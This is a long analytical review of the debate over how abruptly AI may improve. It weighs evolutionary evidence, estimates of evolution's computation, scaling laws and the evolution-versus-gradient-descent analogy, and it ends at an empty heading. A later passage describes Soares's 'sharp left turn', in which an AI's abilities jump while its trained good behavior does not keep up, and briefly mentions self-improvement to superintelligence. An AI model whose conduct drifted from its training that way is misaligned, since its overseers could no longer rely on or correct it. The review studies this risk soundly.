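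The inference fits the facts, but changes other than better algorithms could also have made larger brains advantageous. A richer diet would have made the extra energy easier to supply, and living in larger groups would have made it more useful to outwit others. Brain sizes are better evidence against the claim that every step in intelligence needs exponentially more hardware, because brains grew far less than a hundredfold from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens*.

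### If selection pressure rose

The assumption of steady selection pressure is probably wrong, as Yudkowsky says. As hominids did more with their brains, competition among them would have depended more on brains. If selection for intelligence became ten times as strong after *Homo erectus*, the later step took the equivalent of 18 million years at the original pressure, compared with 3.2 million for the earlier step. If the two steps were equal in size, returns would have fallen almost sixfold without a slowdown appearing in the fossil record.

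He replies with the formulas from 2007. A mutation with advantage s has a 2s chance of spreading, so its average gain in fitness is 2s². If the advantage of a typical improvement had fallen tenfold, each new mutation would have added a hundredth as much on average, and successful mutations would have taken ten times as long to spread. Evolution would nearly have stopped. It did not, so he concludes that improvements to the brain must have stayed valuable. He thinks stronger selection mainly means that humans are much further ahead of chimpanzees than the short time since their split suggests.

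This answer is weaker than it looks, because the formulas measure offspring and the argument is about ability. When people compete with one another, being slightly cleverer than a rival can bring many more children. Yudkowsky concedes this for sexual selection, where everyone prefers the cleverest available mate. An AI working on a scientific problem gains no such advantage from being slightly better. Hominid evolution could therefore have kept up its pace even as each new mutation improved thinking less and less.

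### Evolution's hard steps and the engineers'

Although something that was easy for evolution could still be hard for people, Yudkowsky treats evolution's difficulty as an upper limit, since engineers can reach designs that evolution almost never finds. He would be astonished if engineers took 80 years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and another 90 to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution needed hundreds of millions of years for the first stretch and under 2 million for the second. Humans also share most of their brain structures with chimpanzees, so he sees human intelligence as a small addition to what chimpanzees already have.

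The comparison assumes that engineers will pass through the same stages in the same order. He notes that chess programs had already departed from that order by 2013, because they beat every human player without having most of a chimpanzee's abilities. An AI can be superhuman at some tasks and worse than a mouse at others, in which case the time evolution took to get from one species to another is weak evidence of how long engineers will need to get from one AI to another. An upper limit also has little practical use if it allows engineers as many trials as evolution had, a number that other researchers later tried to estimate.

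The evolutionary record is also a poor guide to how hard intelligence was to evolve, because no one is around to observe a planet where it failed to. Yudkowsky explains this with a crowd of lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks, each of which takes more than five hours on average. Almost all of them fail, and for the few who succeed, a lock that normally takes 100 hours takes no longer, on average, than one that normally takes 10. Their times therefore don't show how hard the locks were, and the evolutionary record may be misleading in the same way.

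However, the lucky lockpickers' successes tend to be spread over the whole five hours. If intelligence required five very hard steps within 4 billion years, the chance that a given step took 5 million years or less is 1 − (1 − 0.00125)^5, or about 0.6%. For the roughly 50 million years between mouse-like ancestors and humans, the same calculation gives about 6%. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that any hidden hard step came earlier, and that the evolution of humans from chimpanzee-like ancestors, which is the part of history he relies on, was about as easy as it looks.

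### Was evolution selecting for technology at all?

The most striking evidence comes from comparing chimpanzees and humans. Their lineages split a few million years ago, and only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky warned that this comparison overstates the difference between individual brains, because humans are far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. If most of the gap came from crossing a threshold at which knowledge starts to accumulate, AI cannot cross it again. He answered that such a young species is unlikely to be near the limit of what sharing knowledge can do, and that AIs could copy whole skills from one to another. But he also acknowledged that the first small amount of sharing may well have been worth more than all later refinements. Quintin Pope later built a fuller objection on this threshold in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*.

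The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, made a different objection, which became the standard reply. He argued that chimpanzees are bad at technology because evolution was not selecting them for it. Their survival and breeding depended little on the abilities that later made humans so successful, so evolution had left out simple changes that could have made them much better at inventing things or learning from one another. Evolution also does not select for skills that will matter only many generations later. And it acts on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge, even if their group gains a great deal.

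Suppose the possible improvements to some ability are worth 8, 4, 2 and 1 points, from easiest to hardest. A search that has always favoured the ability made the 8-point gain long ago and now has only 1-point gains left. A search that has just begun to favour it makes the 8-point gain straight away, even though returns halve at every step. A sudden jump after a change of target is therefore compatible with sharply diminishing returns. Yudkowsky had considered that selection for intelligence might have become stronger, but not that it might have started with almost all the easy improvements still available.

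Christiano expects no such change of target in AI, because developers want useful systems at every stage. If a simple change makes a system much more useful, someone should make it early, so usefulness should rise smoothly. His claim is more about abruptness than speed, and he still expects a much faster acceleration than most economists or AI researchers would predict.

In a 2021 written exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky replied that evolution never selected humans for building nuclear power plants either. It selected them for chipping stone axes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also do physics. He argued that a fairly small genetic change to an ape had therefore produced abilities in a huge range of new areas, so such changes exist, whatever evolution was selecting for. He agreed that the curve would look different if designers aimed for general ability from the start.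 His reply establishes that small design changes can have very wide effects, but an abrupt jump in AI also requires that developers looking for such changes find them late and all at once, which his reply does not establish.

### Ngo's assessment and the replies

More than two and a half years after Christiano's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote that its argument had been influential but had received little scrutiny. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he divided the objection into two questions. One was whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture. The other was whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. He put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second.

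Ngo compared three explanations for why no other species has anything like human language or teaching. He gave 45% to Christiano's, that evolution did not select for these skills directly. Language needs a speaker and a listener who trusts the speaker. Yet chimpanzees help one another in other ways, so selection can overcome such problems. He gave 15% to the possibility that the skills are too complex for a brain that lacks other human-level abilities.

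The remaining 40% went to the idea that culture is of little use until a species is clever and sociable. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability f, a chain of learners lasts on average about 1/(1 − f) steps. Raising f from 90% to 95% lengthens the chain from 10 steps to 20, and 99% gives 100, so slightly better copying can make culture far more useful. In that case the jump came from the nature of the problem, not from evolution's neglect, and AI developers might see a similar jump. A reader objected that some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a sharp change for each skill need not produce a sharp change in how many skills a species can pass on.

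Ngo was more doubtful about the developers. Researchers can overlook good ideas for years, as they did with neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons* (1969). Computing power keeps growing in the meantime, so an idea found late may have a larger effect. Training also shapes the details of a network that nobody understands well, and developers may be unable to specify the abilities they want. They might then train on whatever is easy to measure and hope those abilities follow, much as technology arose as a by-product of evolution. He judged Christiano's argument plausible but "far from fully convincing".

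One commenter thought that Ngo should have changed his view more, given his own probabilities. If Christiano needs a yes to both questions, the chance that he is right is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. Ngo replied that with each step into the details he became less sure that he was arguing about the right thing. Another commenter rejected the comparison between careless evolution and careless researchers, and took Christiano's point to be that evolution was not selecting for culture, regardless of how good a search it is. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra may improve at it suddenly, thanks to years of related mathematics, but nobody would call the earlier years an oversight. On this reading, even developers as blind as evolution would make smooth progress in usefulness if they always kept the more useful system.

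This defence is the best version of the objection, though it assumes developers can tell which systems are more useful. The two men then considered a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for thousands of generations, always choosing those that seem closest to building a technological civilization. AI developers are doing something similar. The commenter expected much smoother progress in the experiment than in human evolution, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

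### A scaled-up primate brain

Both sides make assumptions about what changed in the brain. Yudkowsky held that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees is in the algorithms. He argued that humans would have appeared much sooner if a larger brain had been enough, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. A fourfold increase in brain size over 5 million years is slow, averaging 0.0007% per generation if a generation is 25 years.

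The Brazilian neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel tested how unusual the human brain is by counting its cells. Her method turns brain tissue into a uniform suspension and calculates the total number of cells from the nuclei in a small sample. According to the review *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*, humans have about 86 billion neurons, compared with an estimated 28 billion in chimpanzees and 33 billion in gorillas. The widely cited human figure is uncertain, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the range at 61 to 99 billion, or about 2.2 to 3.5 times the estimate for chimpanzees.

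Apart from its total number of neurons, the human brain is ordinary for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, a 2014 study from Herculano-Houzel's group, reports that it has the expected mass for its number of neurons and the expected volume of cortex for its number of cortical neurons. The ratio of neurons in the cortex to neurons outside the cortex and cerebellum is not the highest among primates. The review *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* concludes that superior human intelligence might simply reflect the larger number of neurons.

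However, the total number of neurons cannot be all that matters. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and fewer than 6 billion are in the cortex, roughly a third as many as in the human cortex.

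These counts weaken the 2013 argument as Yudkowsky stated it. If humans are mainly apes with more neurons, the fossils record the returns to size and contain little evidence about the returns to better design. The counts also suggest another reason growth was slow. The 2014 study proposes that a limited energy supply constrains the brains of other great apes and that human ancestors overcame this limit. Brains could then have grown because energy became easier to get, without any improvement in their algorithms. This fits Christiano's view that a simple change was available all along, but gives a different reason for the delay.

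The same neuron counts support Yudkowsky's case about the speed of AI progress. If having about three times as many neurons made the difference between chimpanzees fishing for termites and humans flying into space, then adding hardware to an existing design can produce enormous gains in ability, and an AI developer can triple the hardware in far less than 5 million years. But the counts are weak evidence for either side because they do not show how the neurons learn. Two brains could follow all these scaling rules and still have different learning algorithms, just as two computers with the same number of transistors can run different programs.

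## 2012 to 2021: Estimates of the computation evolution used

The upper limit that Yudkowsky drew in 2013 from evolution's difficulty depends on how much searching evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom had already tried to express that amount as computation in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), and others made new estimates over the following decade.

### Does evolution's success show that intelligence is easy?

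Shulman, a guest writer in the 2008 debate, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguish two arguments that start from the fact that evolution produced human intelligence. The *argument from problem difficulty* is that a blind process solved the problem, so it cannot be extremely hard, and engineers should solve it before long. The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is that engineers need no insight into intelligence, because a fast enough computer could rerun evolution.

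The argument from problem difficulty depends on some confidence in engineers that cannot come from evolution's record. Someone with enough of that confidence would expect engineers to solve even problems too hard for evolution, and would not need the argument. Both arguments also assume that intelligence was reasonably likely to evolve. The fact that it evolved on Earth cannot show this, because of the observation selection effect that Yudkowsky later illustrated with lockpickers. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10^1000 planets with life, every civilization would come from a planet where it did.

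Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this selection effect. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favor hypotheses on which more observers like them exist. Someone who starts out undecided should then consider easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers in some group, such as evolved intelligent beings. All members of that group find that they evolved, whether evolution was easy or hard, so other evidence is needed to tell which it was.

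Some of this evidence comes from animals outside the human line. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also became clever independently. The selection effect guarantees only that each necessary step happened once, among humanity's ancestors, so these repeated cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain was not extraordinarily hard. They don't show this for the origin of neurons or for the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's. A crow's brain might also work in a way that would not scale up to human intelligence.

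The timing of intelligence's appearance is further evidence about how many very hard steps human ancestry included. If intelligence requires n very hard steps in a row, the chance of completing them all within time t is proportional to t^n. Suppose a planet stays habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence appears with 1.1 billion years left, 80% of the way through. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears this early is 0.8^n. That is 21% for seven steps, but about 2 in 10 billion for a hundred. Human ancestors could therefore have passed a few very hard steps by luck, but not hundreds.

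Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens but does not refute the evolutionary argument. They worry that early neurons might contain a hidden and difficult piece of design. This worry matters less now because networks of much simpler artificial neurons learn well.

### Counting neurons

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on how much computation a rerun of evolution would take. Shulman and Bostrom leave out everything before nervous systems, because engineers have electricity and do not need to reinvent the chemistry of cells. They cite a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that 10^30 to 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth. But the number of creatures is a poor measure of the computation needed, because most of the computation in an evolutionary search usually goes into testing each candidate. Testing a brain requires simulating it, so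 Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead.

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, the world contains 10^24 insect neurons, and the authors add a factor of ten for other animals. A very simple computer model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, for each second of simulated time. A billion years is about 3 × 10^16 seconds, so the total is

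10^25 neurons × 10^3 FLOP per second × 3 × 10^16 seconds = 3 × 10^44 FLOP

The paper estimates that finishing the rerun in one year would take a computer running at 10^37 FLOP per second with this neuron model. Its full range is 10^31 to 10^44, because the most detailed models need millions of times more computation than this one and abstract ones need up to a thousand times less. The lower end seems to be a slip, since the factors in the paper give about 10^34. Japan's K computer, the fastest at the time, ran at 10^16. Speeds had been rising tenfold every 6.7 years, and another century at that pace would have brought them only to about 10^31. Bostrom repeated the estimate in *Superintelligence* (2014).

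Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need much less computation. Much of natural selection goes into things such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring. In dangerous environments, selection may not favor intelligence at all, because animals die before they benefit from learning. Engineers could select for intelligence directly and set tests of gradually rising difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether this would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The one-year rerun would still need 10^32 FLOP per second if the saving were 5 orders of magnitude, but a good graphics card of 2012 would have been enough if it were 25. Their estimate is therefore an upper bound, and it gives little idea of how much lower the real requirement is.

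### Cotra's evolution anchor

Cotra (2020) wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, which would speed up world economic growth from about 3% to about 30% a year. Cotra estimated the computation needed to train such a system from six biological comparisons, or "anchors". One anchor is the total computation evolution used. Another, the computation of a single human lifetime, gives a far smaller figure.

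The evolution anchor assumes that human designs and training methods are hardly more efficient than natural selection starting from a few dozen randomly connected cells. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* describes the underlying premise that most of the work of making an intelligent system is finding its initial structure and learning algorithm.

Cotra guessed that the average ancestor was tiny, and used nematodes, a group of small worms, as the model. About 10^21 of them are alive at a time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, and Cotra allowed 10^4 FLOP per second for each worm. Nervous systems are about 600 million years old, which she rounded to 10^16 seconds. So

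10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

| Factor | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at once | 10^19 insects, plus others | 10^21 nematodes |
| Neurons alive at once | 10^25 | 3 × 10^23 |
| FLOP per second for each neuron | 1,000 | 33 |
| FLOP per second for all animals | 10^28 | 10^25 |
| Seconds | 3 × 10^16 | 10^16 |
| Total FLOP | 3 × 10^44 | 10^41 |

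The neuron figures in Cotra's column assume 302 neurons per worm, the number in the best-studied species. The totals differ by a factor of 3,000, about what one would expect when each is a product of guesses. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* starts from energy instead of neurons and reaches an upper bound of 1.8 × 10^40.

These totals cover only what happens inside nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate the animals' surroundings. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post replied that the surroundings could be fairly simple games, played for a very long time. Doubling Cotra's total would allow 10^4 FLOP per second for simulating each worm's surroundings, which is enough for a simple game but far too little for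 realistic soil. Nobody knows whether simple games would select for general intelligence, so 10^41 is not a guaranteed upper limit.

Cotra expected AI to need less computation than this. She gave about a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with 2020 methods, and only a 10% chance that the evolution anchor was the best guide. Animal populations, for example, are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. She also pointed to AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game *StarCraft II*. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than evolution used in one second. If engineers were no better than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons.

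### Yudkowsky's reply

Cotra's combined forecast gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052, according to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In December 2021 Yudkowsky criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He recalled that around 2006 somebody had estimated evolution's total at about 10^43 operations and concluded that AI was a long way off. Yudkowsky considered the number irrelevant because AI developers use computation completely differently from evolution. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects AI to arrive when computers can draw that much power.

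Yudkowsky argued that the arrival date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at a given level of knowledge. He thought forecasters could plot only the first. Cotra had allowed for better methods by halving the required computation every two to three years. Yudkowsky replied that new methods do not simply reduce the computation required at a steady rate. As he read it, her model implied that researchers using the methods of 2006 could match any AI result of 2021 with about 50 times the computing power, which he found absurd.

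He also argued that the figure of 10^43 was predictably too high. Rerunning evolution appeals to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and knowledge tends to accumulate, so someone was likely to find a method that needed less computation. He did not claim to have foreseen in 2006 that this method would be gradient descent.

Part of the essay argues against a version of the argument from evolution's weakness. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec defends this prediction by saying that evolution is stupid, so people with as much computing power as a brain should soon work out how to arrange it. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same logic, the supercomputers of 1988 should have been better at matching the vision and agility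 of spiders. He still believed that designers could far outdo evolution, but he denied that this could be used to predict when human-level AI would arrive.

His criticism is strongest against anyone who treats evolution's total computation as the most likely requirement. Cotra mostly treated it as a ceiling, and an estimate that is predictably too high can still serve as one. The comparison with 20 watts also overlooks that rerunning evolution would in principle produce intelligence without anyone understanding it, whereas knowing how much power a brain uses does not tell engineers how to build one.

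Events have supported him on which way the estimate was wrong. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on the same blog as the review, credits Cotra with foreseeing how much AI would gain from larger training runs. But it says a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and reports that most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Evolution's total and the largest training runs

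Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run known in late 2026, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies often keep their figures secret, and the true record is probably higher. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates from the available hardware that the largest runs of 2026 used about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Compared with Cotra's total for evolution,

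10^41 / (5 × 10^26) = 2 × 10^14

so evolution used about 200 trillion times as much computation as Grok 4's training. With Nesov's figure the ratio is about 80 trillion. At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP per second, the animals of the world got through as much computation as Grok 4's training in 50 seconds.

No developer will soon close this gap by spending more. Epoch AI finds that the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year and their cost grows 3.5-fold. At those rates, a run would reach 10^41 FLOP after about 20 years but would cost over 100 billion times as much as the largest runs do today.

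However, a training run is only the last part of the designers' search. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* notes that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers' brains also do computation. At Cotra's estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second for a human brain, 100,000 researchers working day and night for ten years would add about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, more than Grok 4's training run. Even if the whole field's search took a million times as much computation as that run, evolution would still have used 200 million times more than the field.

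Much of the remaining gap comes from what the estimates count. Most of the 10^41 FLOP went into worms finding food, and a search for better brains would not need to pay for that. A narrower comparison starts with the split from chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. If 10 million human ancestors were alive at a time, each with a modern brain, their brains performed at most

10^7 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 2 × 10^14 seconds = 2 × 10^36 FLOP

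This figure overestimates evolution's total, since early hominids had smaller brains and there were probably fewer of them. It is 4 billion times the computation used to train Grok 4. But the ratio does not compare the computation needed to produce the same thing, because a human brain and an AI model are not equivalent. The starting points also differ, since this stretch of evolution began with an ape's brain and AI training begins with random numbers.

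### What AI inherited from evolution

Designers also began with much of what evolution had found. They took the idea for artificial neural networks from brains, so they did not have to discover for themselves that a network of simple units can learn. They also knew that intelligence was possible. Moravec compared this to aviation, where birds, bats and insects had shown that something heavier than air could fly.

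Language models inherit even more because they learn from text that people wrote. Cotra calculates that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, trained on roughly as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She also suggests that babies may be born with evolved expectations about faces, language and how objects behave. A model starts without these expectations, but it can learn many of their results from human writing.

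The amount of earlier computation that AI has inherited depends on what is counted. Cotra puts the computation of a human lifetime at about 10^24 FLOP, and roughly 100 billion people have ever lived. Counting all the human thought behind human culture would therefore add at most 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of her 10^41 FLOP total for evolution. But people could create that culture only because they had evolved brains, and nobody knows how much of evolution's computation was necessary to produce those brains. If all of it was, and AI could not have existed without human brains to copy and learn from, then AI required 10^41 FLOP plus the training runs, and its designers have not reduced the total below what evolution used.

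This hardly matters for a forecast of AI progress, because engineers keep the inheritance, as would an AI that took over their work, and the relevant amount is the computation they still need. It matters more for the claim that evolution is an inefficient search, because part of the gap between 10^41 and 5 × 10^26 exists because learning from a finished solution takes less computation than finding one.

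## 2017 to 2023: Deep learning and the dispute over the evolutionary analogy

On 18 October 2017, Google's AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without seeing any human games. Within days Yudkowsky and Hanson were arguing about it, resuming their debate from 2008.

### AlphaGo Zero

Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and they began by imitating expert games. AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which starts with random parameters and improves by playing against itself. Before each move, the program looks ahead at likely continuations, and this search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network towards the moves the search selected. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. After three days,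 the program played better than any human.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge and on specialized parts from many companies. AlphaGo Zero played better without centuries of human Go theory, and a single laboratory had built it from fairly simple components. Yudkowsky also stressed that within about two years Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human, although none had redesigned itself. He admitted that he would have lost money betting against such fast progress.

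The program played nearly five million games in the three days. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play that many. The contrast with centuries of human play therefore shows how fast a computer can practice, but it doesn't show that the program learned more from each game than a person would.

Hanson replied that he had never doubted the power of simple, general tools on narrow tasks. Computers, for example, have long been superhuman at sorting lists and at predicting by linear regression. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more tool of this kind. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected the same of an AI that could do most of the work in the economy. For him, the question was whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world over that whole range of work. He thought progress, averaged over all fields, had been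 slow enough that human-level AI might take centuries.

By December, DeepMind had extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi in a program called AlphaZero. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes the program as able to learn any two-player strategy game from its rules. The method was therefore not specific to Go, but each trained network still played only one game. All three games also have fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear winner, and few tasks in the economy have these features. Hanson was right that the result showed little about general ability, though it counted against his view that good performance usually needs many specialized parts.

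### Scaling laws and Yudkowsky's admission

One reader who leaned towards Hanson said they would change their mind if data over a long period showed AI systems growing more capable without growing more complex. Language models soon provided such data. Their developers train a network to predict the next piece of a text, and improved the results largely by using bigger networks, more text and more computation. The same basic design could translate, write programs and answer questions about law.

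The error in these predictions falls along a smooth curve known as a scaling law. A reader's comment under Byrnes (2025), *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computation needed rises as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. If C is the amount of computation, this means

error ∝ C^(−1/20)

Ten times as much computation then reduces the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes roughly a million times as much (2^20). The curve is regular enough to help with planning. OpenAI predicted some aspects of the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 model, from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation.

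Whether progress looks gradual depends partly on what people measure, because a smooth fall in average error can still produce abrupt gains on particular tasks. If a task has ten steps and all of them must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in 11% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in 60%.

| | Hanson in 2008 | Yudkowsky in 2008 | The position by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
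| Main source of ability | Many small pieces of knowledge and specialized tools | Deep insights into how minds work | A simple general design, trained on a vast amount of human text |
| Who gains | A whole industry | Mostly the system that made the improvement | Several companies with similar models |
| Pace | Gradual, with no project far ahead | A halt or an explosion once an AI rewrites itself | Fast, fairly steady growth directed by people |

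Yudkowsky was closer to right about design, since one simple architecture replaced a great deal of specialized software. But the models also needed the accumulated knowledge that Hanson had emphasized, which they learned from text instead of getting it from programmers. Hanson was closer to right about how widely the gains would spread. His suggestion that human-level AI might be centuries away now looks much less plausible.

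In September 2021, in comments on a debate with Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote that deep learning during the 2010s had scaled up and generalized much faster and earlier than he had described when arguing with Hanson. He took this as a warning that events can be more extreme than the part of a forecast one is sure of. But he had been wrong about the cause as well as the date. In 2008 he expected the big gains to come from an AI that understood and rewrote its own code, but the gains of the 2010s came from people enlarging networks that nobody fully understood.

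In the same discussion, Yudkowsky distinguished a "slide", in which performance rises because developers add computation or training time, from an "edge", where an AI becomes able to improve itself all the way to superintelligence. He was confident that the edge exists, but said he could not predict from his theory how fast a slide would go. Scaling laws describe the slide. They are evidence that broad ability can come from a simple learning method, but they can't show what happens once AI systems do the research themselves.

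### Engineers in evolution's place

In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky contrasted evolution with deliberate design. As neural networks improved, people who worked on AI risk increasingly compared evolution with gradient descent instead. Both are automatic searches, and if they are alike, training may eventually produce a mind that outgrows the process that made it, as humans outgrew evolution.

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that the evolutionary analogy was unlikely to describe the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's. He defined the analogy by three conditions: an "outer" algorithm searches automatically for an "inner" one; the outer algorithm does the real design work, so people do not know how the inner one operates; and the inner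 algorithm is intelligent by itself, without further help from the outer one, as a person can solve a problem without waiting for evolution.

He prefers to compare the genome to the code that trains a network. A lifetime of learning then corresponds to a training run, and an adult's way of thinking corresponds to the trained network. Engineers correspond to evolution because they write the code.

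Byrnes's case is partly historical. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they designed their airplane themselves rather than through a process like evolution. People also designed every well-known learning algorithm up to 2021, apart from a few settings that an automatic search may have tuned. Byrnes thinks this is because automatic search works best where each candidate is quick to test and the solution is too complicated for a person to write. A program that recognizes trucks in photographs meets both conditions, because a computer can run it thousands of times a second and it must capture a lot of detail about how trucks look. A learning algorithm meets neither, because running one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind it are fairly simple.

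Slow trials limit how much a search can design. Suppose an AI needs a year to learn about the world before anyone can judge its learning algorithm, and each comparison of two versions yields one bit of information. Fifty comparisons yield 50 bits, but a one-megabyte program contains 8 million, so the search could tune a few settings but not design the program. Evolution could work with such slow trials because it had hundreds of millions of years and ran huge numbers of them in parallel.

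Byrnes adds that an automatic search would probably find an algorithm that runs slowly. If the search adjusts a network, and the best algorithm needs to sort a list, the network must imitate sorting with many multiplications. A programmer who knew this would use the computer's own fast operations.

The weakest part of his argument, by his own account, concerns systems like GPT-3. Such a model gains a large store of knowledge through gradient descent, and it can also learn from the text in its prompt without any change to its parameters. If a later model could keep extending its knowledge this way indefinitely, all three of his conditions would hold. He doubted that training would produce one, because there is little pressure on a model that already knows the answers to develop the ability to learn them. This suggests that such a model would be hard to produce, but doesn't show that it is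 impossible.

This is all compatible with the view that designers can far outdo evolution. Byrnes expects them to, for reasons close to Yudkowsky's in 2007. But if Byrnes is right, designers are unlikely to repeat evolution's path, and the history of the human brain is a poor guide to how suddenly AI will improve.

### Learning that dies with the learner

In 2022, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, gave the name "sharp left turn" to the idea that AI might repeat the human leap. Soares expected that some AI would eventually master fields far outside its training. Its abilities would jump, but the good behavior its developers had trained into it would not keep up. His central example was humanity, which reached the Moon although evolution had never selected for rocket engineering.

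Pope replied in April 2023 that the human leap had a cause that AI training lacks. He compared two levels of improvement, slow genetic change and fast learning within each life.

1. A generation is born.
2. Its members learn throughout their lives, in billions of small steps.
3. They die, and everything they learned is lost.
4. Because some had more offspring than others, the next generation's genes are slightly different.

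Only the last step carries anything forward. Humans added another channel, because they pass part of what they learn to the next generation through culture. Pope puts rough numbers on the difference. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about

2 × 20 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.2 × 10^9 updates

Evolution makes one update per generation. If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns, it still gains about 120,000 updates in the same time, so it advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as evolution.

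This figure depends on treating one update to a brain as worth one round of natural selection. Pope thinks the brain's update is probably worth more, but it could also be worth less. Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that allows 600 bits per generation in a population of 10,000 under weak selection. If evolution came near that limit and a brain update were worth one bit, culture would be only about 200 times as fast. That is still a large jump, and most reasonable changes to Pope's numbers do not reverse his conclusion.

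On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, but the rate of progress jumped because learning that had always been going on began to accumulate. Hanson had argued something similar in the earlier debate, treating humanity's advantage over chimpanzees as a one-time gain from culture.

Pope argues that no comparable gain is available to AI developers. They use most of their computation to train one large model and save the result, rather than training millions of small models for billions of steps each, changing the design slightly and then deleting them all. Some researchers have tried two-level training, in which an outer process improves an inner learner. One well-known method used 10 to 40 times as much computation on the inner level as on the outer, and other researchers later matched its performance with almost no inner level.

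Developers train each new model from scratch, but reusing the work done on earlier models would add little. If each model takes g times as much computation to train as the one before, all the earlier models together took only about 1/(g − 1) as much as the newest, or 11% when g = 10.

Pope also doubted that all the experiments behind GPT-4's design had used as much computation as the final training run. That may be wrong, given how much of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, but his argument doesn't depend on it. In his account, the human leap required learning within lifetimes to take about a billion times as many steps as evolution. Even if the experiments used several times as much computation as the final run, that difference would be far smaller.

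Pope objects to using evolution as evidence for very fast AI progress, but he does not rule out such progress. AI systems might speed up AI research, and the pace might rise sharply once they contribute more than people do. They might also collect their own training data, for instance by running biological experiments much faster than human scientists. Pope expects either change to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly release a learning process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

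He says less about why only humans developed culture to this degree, which Ngo had tried to explain. If a small improvement in the brain made such culture possible, AI might have similar thresholds.

### Replies to Pope

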